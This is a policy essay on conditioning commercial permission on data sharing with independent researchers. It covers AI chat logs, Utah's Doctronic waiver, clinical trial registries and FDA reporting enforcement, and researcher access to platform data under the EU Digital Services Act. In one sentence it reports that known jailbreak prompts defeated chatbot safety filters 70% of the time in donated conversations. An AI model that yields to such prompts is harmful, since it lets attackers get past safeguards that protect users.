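# Conditioning commercial permission on data sharing with independent researchers

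## What does it mean to make permission depend on sharing data with researchers?

A data condition is a term of a licence, approval or exemption that requires the holder to make specified data available to researchers. For example, a state may let a casino open only if the casino hands over records of how its customers gamble, or may exempt a company from a rule if the company reports what happens. Governments have tried such conditions, and looser versions of them, in medicine, gambling, transport and online media, mostly where a company's own records are the best evidence of whether its product harms people.

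Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent candidate for such a condition. Firms that run chatbots keep records of what people ask and what the systems answer, but outsiders have seen little of them. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), an August 2024 paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights nonprofit, found no major AI company that had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. The privacy policies of the five chatbots Nicholas checked showed that all five companies monitored how people used their products.

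An independent researcher studies a company's product without the company employing them, directing the work or holding a veto over it. This definition can include an analyst at a charity but excludes a professor on the company's payroll. AI companies' veto power is still in dispute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later. The following month Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. An evaluator who accepts such control may still do good work but is not independent under this definition.

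### Four arrangements

Casinos licensed under Massachusetts's 2011 casino law must give their loyalty-card data to the state gaming commission, which must pass on an anonymised version for "qualified researchers". A casino that breaks the law puts its licence at risk.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a 12-month waiver for Doctronic, a company whose AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions. In return, the company sends Utah monthly figures, redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases, and any complaints or adverse health outcomes it learns of. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says the purpose of such pilots is to let the state gather data and report to the legislature.

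The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires data sharing without making it a condition of permission to operate. Article 40 gives researchers rights to data from services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as very large platforms or search engines. Platforms do not need the Commission's permission to open for business, so one that withholds data faces proceedings for breaking the law rather than the loss of a permit.

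A company can also share data because it chooses to. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a voluntary programme that gives outside organisations secure access to early versions of its models, but not to records of how the public uses them. Twitter once ran an academic interface through which researchers could collect posts, and Nicholas recommends it as a model, though it no longer exists. Before the DSA, platform research in Europe depended on companies sharing data voluntarily, and according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), this left outside researchers with limited possibilities.

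These arrangements differ most in what a company loses by refusing. A casino could lose its whole business. A company with a waiver has to follow the same rule as everyone else again, so its loss may be large or almost nothing, depending on what the waiver was worth. In a voluntary programme, a company can simply stop sharing data.

### Six things to settle

Whatever its legal form, an arrangement has to settle who holds the data, what triggers the duty to share, which data the duty covers, who may receive them, who decides on requests, and what happens if access is refused.

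It is less obvious who holds the data with AI than with a casino. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on bodies that would check AI tools, separates "upstream" information, such as training data and test results, from "downstream" information, such as operational logs and complaints. The developer holds the upstream information. The downstream information sits with the organisations that deploy and use the tool, and often nobody collects it. A condition that binds only the developer could therefore miss the hospital or bank where the relevant events took place. Nicholas notes that some AI companies also let business customers opt for zero retention, in which case the developer has no log to hand over.

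What triggers the data-sharing requirement determines which companies avoid it. A threshold of 45 million users leaves out smaller services, however dangerous they are. A requirement attached to an exemption applies only to companies that ask for the exemption.

Lawmakers can list the data in advance, as Massachusetts did, or let researchers ask for what they need. Asking is hard because, as the Weizenbaum Institute points out, researchers applying under the DSA have to request specific data without inside knowledge of what platforms collect. Platforms are supposed to publish data catalogues to help with this, but the catalogues need not be complete.

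Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the DSA's conditions for researchers who want non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator, decides whether applicants qualify, and those who do become "vetted researchers" for a single project.

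It matters a good deal that an authority, rather than the company, decides. Platforms use their own application forms for data that are already public on their sites, and Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* describes some of the terms researchers must accept. YouTube's terms forbid deriving insights into its "usage, revenue" or any other aspect of its business. TikTok's forbid disclosing "aggregated data", the form in which most quantitative research appears, and X's forbid monitoring "sensitive events".

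A platform can object to a request for non-public data without refusing it outright. Within 15 days of receiving the request, it can ask for a change on the ground that it lacks the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities for its security or confidential information, but it must propose another way to meet the request's purpose. In Utah, a company that fails to meet its obligations must produce a plan to correct the failure, and the agreement lapses if the state finds the plan inadequate.

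### Regulator, public or researcher

*The Many Faces of Data Access* (Ausloos and de Souza, 2025) distinguishes kinds of access by purpose. Regulators need data to carry out an official function, the public needs it to hold companies to account, and researchers need it to study effects. People often mistake data sent to a regulator for data opened to researchers.

That mistake is easy to make with the Utah agreement. Doctronic's reports go to a state office, and the terms don't entitle outside researchers to see them, although anyone may be able to get some of them through the state's public-records law. The DSA deliberately separates regulators' access to data from researchers' access. Authorities may demand data from a platform to check that it obeys the law, but they may use the data only for that purpose, so a regulator can hold everything a researcher would want and be unable to share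 it.

Sharing data with selected researchers also differs from publishing it to everyone. Companies that run clinical trials must in many cases post summary results in a public registry, and the DSA has a Transparency Database that tracks platforms' content-moderation decisions almost in real time. Public data have the great advantage that anyone can check them, but they must be safe for anyone to see, so they tend to be summaries or standard entries. Selected researchers can work with more detailed and sensitive records because they have been vetted and can be made to follow safeguards. A common safeguard is a secure environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers analyse the data without taking copies away.

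### What the records contain

Deployment logs are an operator's records of how an AI system is used: prompts, outputs, tool calls (the system's requests to other software), times, model version and safety-filter decisions.

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a pharmacy's chatbot that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The system queries a drug-interaction database and receives a warning, but still answers that ibuprofen is fine with food. She presses the button for a new answer, and this time it advises against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding. The log would contain her question, both answers, the database query and the warning, the time of each step, the model version, her request for a second answer, and the safety filter's decision to let the conversation proceed.

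With 100,000 such logs, a researcher could count how often the first answer contradicted the database and whether this happened less often with a new model version. The log would not show whether she took the tablets. In a similar example from Nicholas, a request for help with an email about an unpaid bill could come from a fraudster or from someone dreading an awkward conversation, and the text would look the same.

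Incident data are reports of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, along with the records needed to explain those events. Suppose another customer of the same pharmacy reads only the first answer, takes ibuprofen for a week and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The pharmacy's incident report might give the date, the chatbot and its model version, the injury and its severity, how the pharmacy found out (a complaint from the patient's son), what it has changed since, and the conversation log. If a pharmacist had spotted the tablets at the till and stopped the sale, the report would describe a near miss.

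Ten incident reports could come from a thousand conversations or from ten million, and only logs can show how many there were. But logs seldom show what happened to users afterwards, such as a hospital admission, which incident reports can record.

### Why outsiders, and at what cost

The pharmacy could count its chatbot's contradictions in an afternoon, but it would have little reason to publish the result, which might drive away customers and invite lawsuits. The general argument for outside research is that the company knows more about its product than anyone else and has reasons to keep bad news to itself. HIIG's *Why access rights to platform data for researchers restrict, not promote* (2024) finds this kind of suspicion behind years of parliamentary hearings with the heads of technology platforms. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* observes that firms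 often have no obligation to share what they find and sometimes have duties to their shareholders to keep it private. AlgorithmWatch's *Operationalizing Research Access in Platform Governance* (2020), which looked for lessons in European pollution reporting, says regulated parties have strong incentives to oppose, avoid and obstruct demands for transparency, which it calls the incentive problem.

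Testing a system from outside is no substitute for usage data, because a test shows what the system can do, not what happens when people use it. Nicholas gives two examples. Parents and teachers expected ChatGPT to cause a surge in cheating, but early research found that high-school students were cheating no more than before. In 2024, shortly after tests had found chatbots giving false information about US elections, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Without data on how many people had been asking such questions, and what they asked, nobody outside Google could judge whether this protected voters from errors or made it harder for them to inform themselves.

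But sharing data also has drawbacks, and the most serious is the risk to privacy. People consult chatbots about their health, use them for therapy and for sexual purposes, and paste in their employers' source code. Deleting names may not prevent re-identification, which means working out who someone is from the details that remain. If the woman on warfarin also mentioned her village and her job, a neighbour could identify her. Users who fear exposure may also stop asking questions whose answers would have helped them.

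Sharing data can expose a company's trade secrets. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley spent about $300 training an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and it came close to the quality of the leading commercial models of the time. A competitor with access to a company's full logs could presumably do better. A person who knew of past dealings with the AI labs told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can be the same information the labs regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

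Security and the risk of misuse are also reasons to limit access. Logs record the prompts that defeated a safety filter. In WildChat, a collection of conversations that users donated in return for free access to OpenAI's models, attempts with publicly known "jailbreak" prompts succeeded 70% of the time. This finding is valuable, but the underlying records would also help an attacker, and people acting in bad faith can pose as researchers.

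Data sharing is also expensive. Companies must prepare the data, authorities must vet applicants, and researchers need legal and technical skills that many of them lack. Ausloos and de Souza warn that too many new access rules can overwhelm the poorly funded groups they are meant to help, and leave the advantage with those who can afford the work of using them.

An objection on these grounds may be sincere, convenient, or both. Facebook shut down the NYU Ad Observer, a browser extension through which volunteers donated the political advertisements they saw, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The agency replied that the settlement did not forbid the project, and rebuked Facebook for using the settlement "as a pretext to advance other aims". For non-public data under the DSA, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency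 says that commercial considerations can justify a more secure means of access but not an automatic refusal, and this seems right in principle.

### Three tests

A data condition on AI would have to be workable, enforceable and useful. It is workable if the records exist, someone can make them safe to study, and companies, authorities and researchers can bear the cost. It is enforceable if an authority has the legal power to impose it, can tell when a company withholds or degrades data, and can set a penalty that the company would rather avoid. It is useful if researchers learn something they could not have learned otherwise, and companies, regulators or users act differently as a result.

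Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. Massachusetts has had a statute backed by the power to revoke a casino's licence since 2011. But according to CPTV's *Public health leaders drop data lawsuit against MA gambling commission*, the data had still not reached researchers in 2024, when public health leaders sued the gaming commission, and a portal for researchers came only afterwards. The power to revoke a licence did not help them because their lawsuit was against the commission, not a casino.

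## Did clinical trial registries make companies disclose, and did that change medicine?

A clinical trial registry is a public database where the people running a trial describe it at the start and, under some laws, later post its results. The US National Library of Medicine runs the largest, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Registries exist because companies and scientists tend to publish the trials that favour a treatment and leave the rest unpublished, so a doctor who reads every journal article can still overrate a drug.

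Governments and journal editors have demanded trial registration, and later results reporting, for about twenty years, sometimes by setting conditions and sometimes by threatening fines. It is unusually easy to check how well this has worked, because once a trial is on a public list, anyone can work out when its results are due and look for them.

### One trial, from registration to warning letter

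In January 2014 Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, registered a trial of Diclegis, its pill for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant girls aged 12 to 17. trials.co's *A Multicenter Trial of the Efficacy and Safety of Diclegis®* reproduces the registry entry, which lists eight US clinics, the lead investigators and 14 grounds for excluding a participant. The entry also includes the plan to assign the girls at random to Diclegis or a placebo for two weeks and compare the change in their nausea scores by day 15. Fixing that comparison in advance matters because a trial measures many things, and a company could otherwise choose whichever looked best as its main outcome afterwards.

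The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 and its detailed rules, 42 CFR Part 11, require a "responsible party", normally the trial's sponsor, to register every "applicable clinical trial". According to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), the term roughly covers controlled trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and devices, if the trial has a US site, has FDA permission for the research, or tests a product made in the US and exported for the study. It excludes phase 1 trials, usually the first small tests in people, and small feasibility studies of devices. The sponsor must register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Duchesnay registered its trial about five weeks before it began.

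Results are due one year after the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the main outcome. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*, sponsors fill in tables on participants' characteristics, progress through the trial, primary and secondary outcomes, and adverse events. The National Library of Medicine checks the tables for quality. The posting excludes individual patients' records, although some sponsors place them in separate repositories. Replying to a petition about its enforcement, FDA (2024) noted that the tables are only part of what a company submits when it applies to sell a product, and that they are generally not enough on their own to judge the product's safety or efficacy.

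A sponsor can delay reporting results for up to two more years by certifying that the product is still unapproved or that it wants approval for a new use, but it must report within 30 days if the FDA grants approval sooner. It can also request an extension for good cause, such as a natural disaster at a trial site or the long illness of key staff, or a waiver in extraordinary circumstances. Each request must come before the results are due, but *Unreported clinical trial of the week* (DeVito, Persaud and Goldacre, 2018) reported that the registry appeared to accept certificates from sponsors who applied late.

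A certificate was no use to Duchesnay because the FDA had already approved Diclegis for nausea in pregnancy in 2013. The company collected the last primary-outcome data for its trial on 31 March 2017, so it owed results by 31 March 2018. That June, DeVito and colleagues found no results in the registry or a journal. They thought the missing results mattered because a reanalysis of an earlier trial had found no clinically important difference between the drug and a placebo. Persaud had co-written several papers on the drug. FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that follows overdue trials, still listed the results as missing on its page *NCT02045901* in April 2025, 2,559 days after they were due.

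A year later, in March 2026, the FDA sent Duchesnay a "pre-notice", a letter that asks for voluntary correction. The agency wrote that the company had entered results into the registry's system as recently as June 2022 but had never completed the submission, and gave it 30 days to reply. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent Duchesnay a noncompliance letter in October. By then, the 131 girls who took part in the trial had been waiting more than eight years for its results.

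In July 2020 the FDA asked Acceleron Pharma for the results of a phase 2 trial of its kidney cancer treatment, but the company did not supply them. In April 2021 the agency sent Acceleron a formal notice of noncompliance. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Food and Drug Administration Takes First-Ever Enforcement Action* identifies this as the first such notice to any trial sponsor. The regulatory news service RAPS reported that Acceleron filed the results, which were negative, within a day.

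### What a company loses by refusing

Trial registration rose sharply when journal editors made it a condition of publication. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, accusing it of hiding trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents. That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that its members would not publish a trial unless its sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials starting from July 2005, and older trials had until mid-September 2005 to register.

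Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of registered trials rose 73% in five months, from 13,153 to 22,714, although no government had fined anyone. Companies registered to get their trials into leading journals, which they wanted because doctors read them, and registration cost very little by comparison.

But editors did not apply the condition strictly. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 published trials and found that fewer than half had been adequately registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clear primary outcome. Of those that had, 31% showed some discrepancy between the registered outcome and the published one. The condition also does not bind a company that would rather not publish,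 and it does not require companies to post results in a registry.

Ethics approval is a stronger condition, because a company cannot lawfully start a trial without it. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, has called for registration before recruitment since 2008, and the UK's Health Research Authority made registration a condition of a favourable ethics opinion in 2013. But an ethics committee gives its approval at the start, so the sponsor already has it by the time results are due.

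Grant conditions can cover more of a trial's life. US law requires agencies to withhold money from grantees who fail to report, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes registration and reporting a term of its awards, even for trials that the 2007 Act does not cover. However, the FDA says it cannot enforce a duty that comes only from a grant, so enforcement is left to the funder. The health department's Office of Inspector General (2022), in *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported in Accordance With Federal Requirements*, examined 72 NIH-funded trials and found that more than half had reported late or not at all, and that NIH had continued to fund the researchers responsible. Grant conditions also do not apply to companies that pay for their own trials.

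The obvious way to enforce disclosure would be to make it a condition of approval to sell a drug. US law comes close to this. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* notes that an applicant must certify that it has complied with the registry's rules. Omitting the certificate or knowingly falsifying it is an offence. But the rules on delay weaken this requirement, because a company testing an unapproved product can usually postpone reporting its results until 30 days after approval. The results of the trials behind an application may therefore not be due when the FDA makes its decision.

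| Lever | Who holds it | What a company risks by refusing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal policy | Editors | Publication in those journals | Registration |
| Ethics approval (UK) | Ethics committees | Permission to start the trial | Registration |
| Trial authorisation (EU) | National regulators | Permission to start the trial | Registration |
| Grant terms (US) | NIH and other funders | Present and future grants | Registration and results |
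| FDA Amendments Act (US) | FDA | A fine, after a formal notice | Registration and results |
| Clinical Trials Regulation, Article 37 (EU) | National regulators | Penalties under national law | Results |

Apart from grants, the true conditions in the table all concern registration, while the duty to post results is enforced mainly by the threat of a penalty. This is mostly because a company registers a trial before it gets something it wants and posts the results afterward.

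Some evidence suggests that companies report results after approval when a regulator has more control over them. When the FDA approves a drug, it often requires further studies or accepts a company's promise to do them. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) summarises a paper in *JAMA Network Open* which found that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the great majority of the results. The companies had something to lose, since they had a product on the market and continuing business with the agency. But the FDA also specifies these studies one by one, so its attention may explain the companies' record as much as their fear of loss does.

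### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the EU, a company cannot avoid registering a drug trial, because applying for permission to run it creates the registry entry. Under the Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, sponsors apply through a single online system, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS), which also supplies the public registry.

Article 37 separately requires the sponsor to submit a summary of the results within a year of the end of the trial, with a version for lay readers. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), member states authorise and supervise trials, the European Commission makes sure that countries apply the regulation, and the agency runs CTIS. The agency can send reminders, but the 30 national regulators hold the power to punish a sponsor.

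The European Medicines Agency makes much fuller information public. Under its Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015, the agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine throughout the EU. These reports can run to thousands of pages and include the trial's protocol and statistical methods. Companies propose redactions to protect commercially confidential information and patients' identities, and the agency decides whether to accept them. A company cannot avoid disclosure by failing to report, because it has already given the agency the documents to get its medicine approved.

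This makes disclosure depend on the agency instead. The agency suspended publication in December 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines but did not resume publishing reports on other new medicines until September 2023. The policy also does not cover trials that never become part of an application, such as trials of a drug that a company abandons.

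The UK changed its law most recently. Since 28 April 2026, the Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025 have required sponsors to register drug trials before recruiting anyone, to publish a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end, and to offer participants an understandable account of the results. The Health Research Authority already registers most trials itself by sending their details to a public registry. Results from a trial that ended on the day the law took effect are not due until April 2027, so there is no compliance record yet.

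### How many trials report

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) gives the most detailed count for the United States. Of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had reported within the year allowed and 64% had reported at all. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and hospitals. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found a similar gap in the older EU registry, with results for 68% of trials with a commercial sponsor and 11% of the rest. Companies have therefore disclosed more than the overall figures suggest, perhaps because they employ staff to report results.

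In March 2026 the FDA did its own count and found that 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results in the registry. That group covered trials that tested a treatment, had a US link and an FDA-regulated product, and were past their deadline, but left out phase 1 trials and device feasibility studies. On 30 March the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. King & Spalding point out that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined or how many of the trials concerned devices. If the 3,000 trials are roughly the 29.6%, the FDA must have looked at about 10,000.

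Some of the recipients had probably done nothing wrong. Some may have submitted results that had not yet passed the library's quality check, and others may have held a valid certificate of delay or an extension. Some of the trials may not be covered at all, since "highly likely" is a judgement from registry data, and the FDA had admitted two years earlier that no software could reliably identify applicable trials. FDA staff have to read confidential documents to be sure. For example, sponsors don't have to report results for a trial that ended before 18 January 2017 if the FDA never approved the product, and a registry entry won't always make that clear.

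The 29.6% can also make compliance look better than it is, because a trial that reported five years late counts as a success. In 2021 DeVito told RAPS that around 70% of covered trials eventually reported and fewer than 40% met the deadline. The methods differ, so the two figures don't establish a trend, but there is no sign in the FDA's number that reporting improved much in between.

The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers in the field, say they think this is true of a limited number of cases. In their experience, sponsors usually miss the deadline because staff leave, nobody knows whose job it is, or the original sponsor has ceased to exist. Duchesnay's half-finished 2022 entry would fit their account, but Acceleron's case fits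 Makary's better, because the company filed its negative results within a day once it faced a fine. Nobody can settle the question from the registry, because it doesn't show why a result is missing.

The new EU system, CTIS, has not started well. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports on a study he led of the first 234 trials with results due in CTIS. Sponsors of 116 reported on time, 20 reported late, and 98 (42%) had made no substantive results public. Bruckner runs TranspariMED, a campaign for disclosure, but his team has put all its data and code online. The sample is also early and small. CTIS holds more than 8,400 trials, and the first to finish are bound to be mostly short.

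Bruckner's team also opened the files and found 47 documents that were supposed to contain results but left out data on a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. In some, the researchers could not tell whether the trial had recruited anyone. The EU system let sponsors upload any PDF, and apparently no regulator had checked what the files contained. According to TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*, the United States spends up to $14.5 million a year checking submissions, which often need several rounds of review. This review is slow and annoys sponsors, but without it a company can formally meet a reporting duty without telling researchers anything.

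After the study, 20 health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency, which replied within about three weeks. The agency had begun emailing sponsors and had given national regulators a way to track missing results. It also promised to publish the number of trials with results by the end of 2026. TranspariMED welcomed this, but still wants a public list of those who have failed to report and checks on the quality of the results that are submitted.

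### Why nobody has paid a fine

No sponsor appears to have ever paid a fine in the United States for failing to report results. The FDA said it had not pursued one as of December 2023, and McDermott found the same in April 2026. The agency sent its first pre-notice in 2013 and had sent 232 by April 2026. In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on penalties listed eight formal notices, with no fine amounts. If the October letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, were both formal notices, the total is now ten.

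The statute, as quoted in the FDA's letter to Duchesnay, allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations proved in a single proceeding. A violator that has not corrected the violation within 30 days of a formal notice also faces up to $10,000 for each further day. The government raises these amounts every year for inflation, which is why Greenberg Traurig gives the daily maximum as $15,107, while McDermott gives the statute's original amounts.

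The maximum for a sponsor that corrects the violation *d* days after the notice, where *d* is more than 30, is therefore

A + A × (*d* − 30),

where A is the current inflation-adjusted amount. With A at $15,107, a company that waited 100 days would owe at most 71 × $15,107, or about $1.07 million. One that posted its results on day 29 would owe at most $15,107.

The daily charge starts only after the FDA sends a formal notice, not on the date the results were due. If the FDA had sent Duchesnay a notice the day after its deadline in 2018, and the company had ignored it until April 2025, the maximum charge would have reached about $38 million at today's rate. The agency sent no formal notice in those seven years, so the daily charge never started.

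This also puts a well-known estimate in doubt. In February 2023 a student group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to enforce the law. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Accused of Laxity Over Posting of Clinical Trial Results* (2023) reported the group's claim that the agency had left as much as $39 billion in penalties uncollected. The FDA had sent four formal notices by then, so it could not have collected anything like that amount, but the figure gives an idea of the penalties that might have been possible if the agency had sent notices promptly.

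In its petition, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to send more notices of both kinds, including at least 250 pre-notices a year, to impose fines where appropriate, to reorder its priorities and to publish a list of pre-notices. The FDA agreed to publish the list and to consider the new priorities if it ever revised its guidance, but refused the rest.

On fines, the FDA first argued that courts leave enforcement decisions to an agency's discretion. It added that to fine a company it would have to assemble evidence and witnesses, and prove the violation on the balance of probabilities at a hearing before an administrative law judge. The company could then appeal to a departmental board, and after that to a federal court. The FDA preferred companies to comply voluntarily, and said that all five sponsors to which it had by then sent formal notices had resolved their cases.

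The agency said of the 250 pre-notices that its staff must check each trial by hand, and that it had to weigh this work against other tasks, such as following up inspections of trials. It added that its inspectors had found few violations of the registry rules in more than 430 inspections since 2017. That is hard to reconcile with the 29.6% it reported two years later, unless the sponsors it inspects are better organised than the rest.

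The two sides also disagreed about which missing results matter most. The students wanted the FDA to start with NIH-funded trials of approved products, and to treat widely used drugs as the most urgent. The agency puts trials of unapproved products first, arguing that doctors can already read about approved products in their labels and in the agency's published reviews. This argument is reasonable for trials that the FDA has reviewed, but weaker for a trial like Duchesnay's, which began after the drug's approval and tested it in a younger group.

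The agency's best argument is that formal notices work without a fine, but this also suggests that it should send more of them. It has sent 232 pre-notices in about 13 years. At that pace, it would need more than 160 years to cover the 3,000 trials it wrote about in March 2026. Some pre-notices produced no results because the company no longer existed, and the agency closed those cases. A sponsor who knows these numbers has little reason to worry about a fine, though it may worry about other legal risks. Greenberg Traurig warns that patients suing a company could use an FDA notice as evidence that it concealed a risk, and McDermott sees a danger of securities-fraud claims against companies that praised a drug while withholding bad results.

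### What disclosure changed

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) gives the best measure of the problem that registries were meant to solve. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the FDA about all its trials, including the failures, and the agency's reviews of approved drugs become public. Turner and colleagues obtained the reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for the same trials.

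Sponsors had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 were published in a way that, in the authors' view, conveyed a positive result, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor reading the journals would have seen 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive, whereas the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 trials positive. The published articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked, by 32% overall and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but by a smaller margin.

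This is strong evidence because it compares two accounts of the same trials, so differences between patients, drugs or periods cannot explain the gap. However, it mostly covers the period before compulsory registration, so it cannot show whether registration helped. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, with 30 trials. This time sponsors had openly published seven of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect was about half as large. Reporting had improved, but six of the 15 remained unpublished, and the improvement could have come from registries, lawsuits, bad publicity or all of these.

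In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) tried to observe directly how registration affected results. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Only the later trials had registered their primary outcome in advance.

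Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers used to be free to choose which outcome to present as the main one. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which they might have presented as the main result if they had not registered an outcome. Kaplan and Irvin also checked two rival explanations. Later trials were no less likely to use a placebo as the comparison, and industry sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a positive result.

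Still, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from other changes around the same time. Heart patients were getting better routine care by 2000, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute may already have tested the most promising treatments. Journals were also demanding fuller reports of trial methods. Registration came to all the trials at about the same time, so there are no unregistered later trials to compare with the registered ones. The comparison also can't show which of the 17 earlier benefits were false. Researchers in these public trials had less reason than a company to hide a bad result, so the study provides little evidence about commercial disclosure. It also provides little evidence about results reporting, which became a legal requirement only in 2007.

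Disclosure has changed patients' treatment at least once. When GlaxoSmithKline settled the paroxetine lawsuit in 2004, it agreed to put its trial results on a public website. Nissen and Wolski used that website to find trials of the company's diabetes drug rosiglitazone, many of them unpublished, for *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes* (2007). They pooled 42 trials and found 43% higher odds of a heart attack among patients taking the drug. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency suspended it and the FDA severely restricted its use. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions three years later, after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the added risk.

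## Has the EU's platform law given researchers the data it promises?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers rights to a platform's own records, including some that the public never sees. This is more ambitious than a clinical trial registry, which shows everyone the same summary tables. But the results so far are poor. Researchers have obtained some public data, but access varies greatly between platforms, and the European Commission has fined X for obstructing access. By mid-September 2026, nobody had obtained any non-public data.

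### Two routes

Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that anyone can already see on a platform, such as public posts and the number of times people shared them. A right to this data is useful because a researcher studying disinformation may need a million posts, which nobody can collect by hand. Researchers get them through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program requests data from another, or by scraping, which means using software to copy what appears on a site's pages. They apply to the company, which decides whether to give them access.

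Paragraph 4 covers non-public data. The Commission's examples include the posts individual users saw and responded to, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, tests of new features and content moderation records. Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, which can order the company to supply the data.

| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publicly accessible | Non-public |
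| Who decides | The company | The coordinator in the platform's EU home country |
| Must applicants belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
| Must they publish results free of charge? | No | Yes |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the coordinator that decides on access is usually the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It cannot help with public data, which researchers must request from the company themselves, according to its guide for applicants, *Article 40 DSA*.

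### X and public data

Paragraph 12 began to bind X on 28 August 2023. Earlier that year the company had closed the free interface that Twitter offered academics, and for the next ten weeks researchers who wanted posts in bulk had to buy the same subscriptions as businesses. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a subscription for 10,000 posts a month cost about $100 a month, the next cost $5,000, and the largest started at $42,000. Users publish several hundred million posts a day on the site.

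The Commission had evidence that researchers halted or cancelled more than a hundred projects, some of them EU-funded, between April and November 2023. Researchers who later regained access could not fully make up the loss, because disinformation and hate speech often disappear from X within weeks. X replied that researchers could have had free access by writing to a general email address on its help pages, but none of the researchers the Commission interviewed had known of any way to apply.

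X published an application form on 9 November 2023. It received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none before 26 January 2024. Three employees assessed the applications alongside their other work. In January 2026, Republicans in the US House of Representatives published a copy of the decision with most of the acceptance figures redacted. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) cites one figure that was not redacted, an acceptance rate of 4.7% in May 2024. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X.

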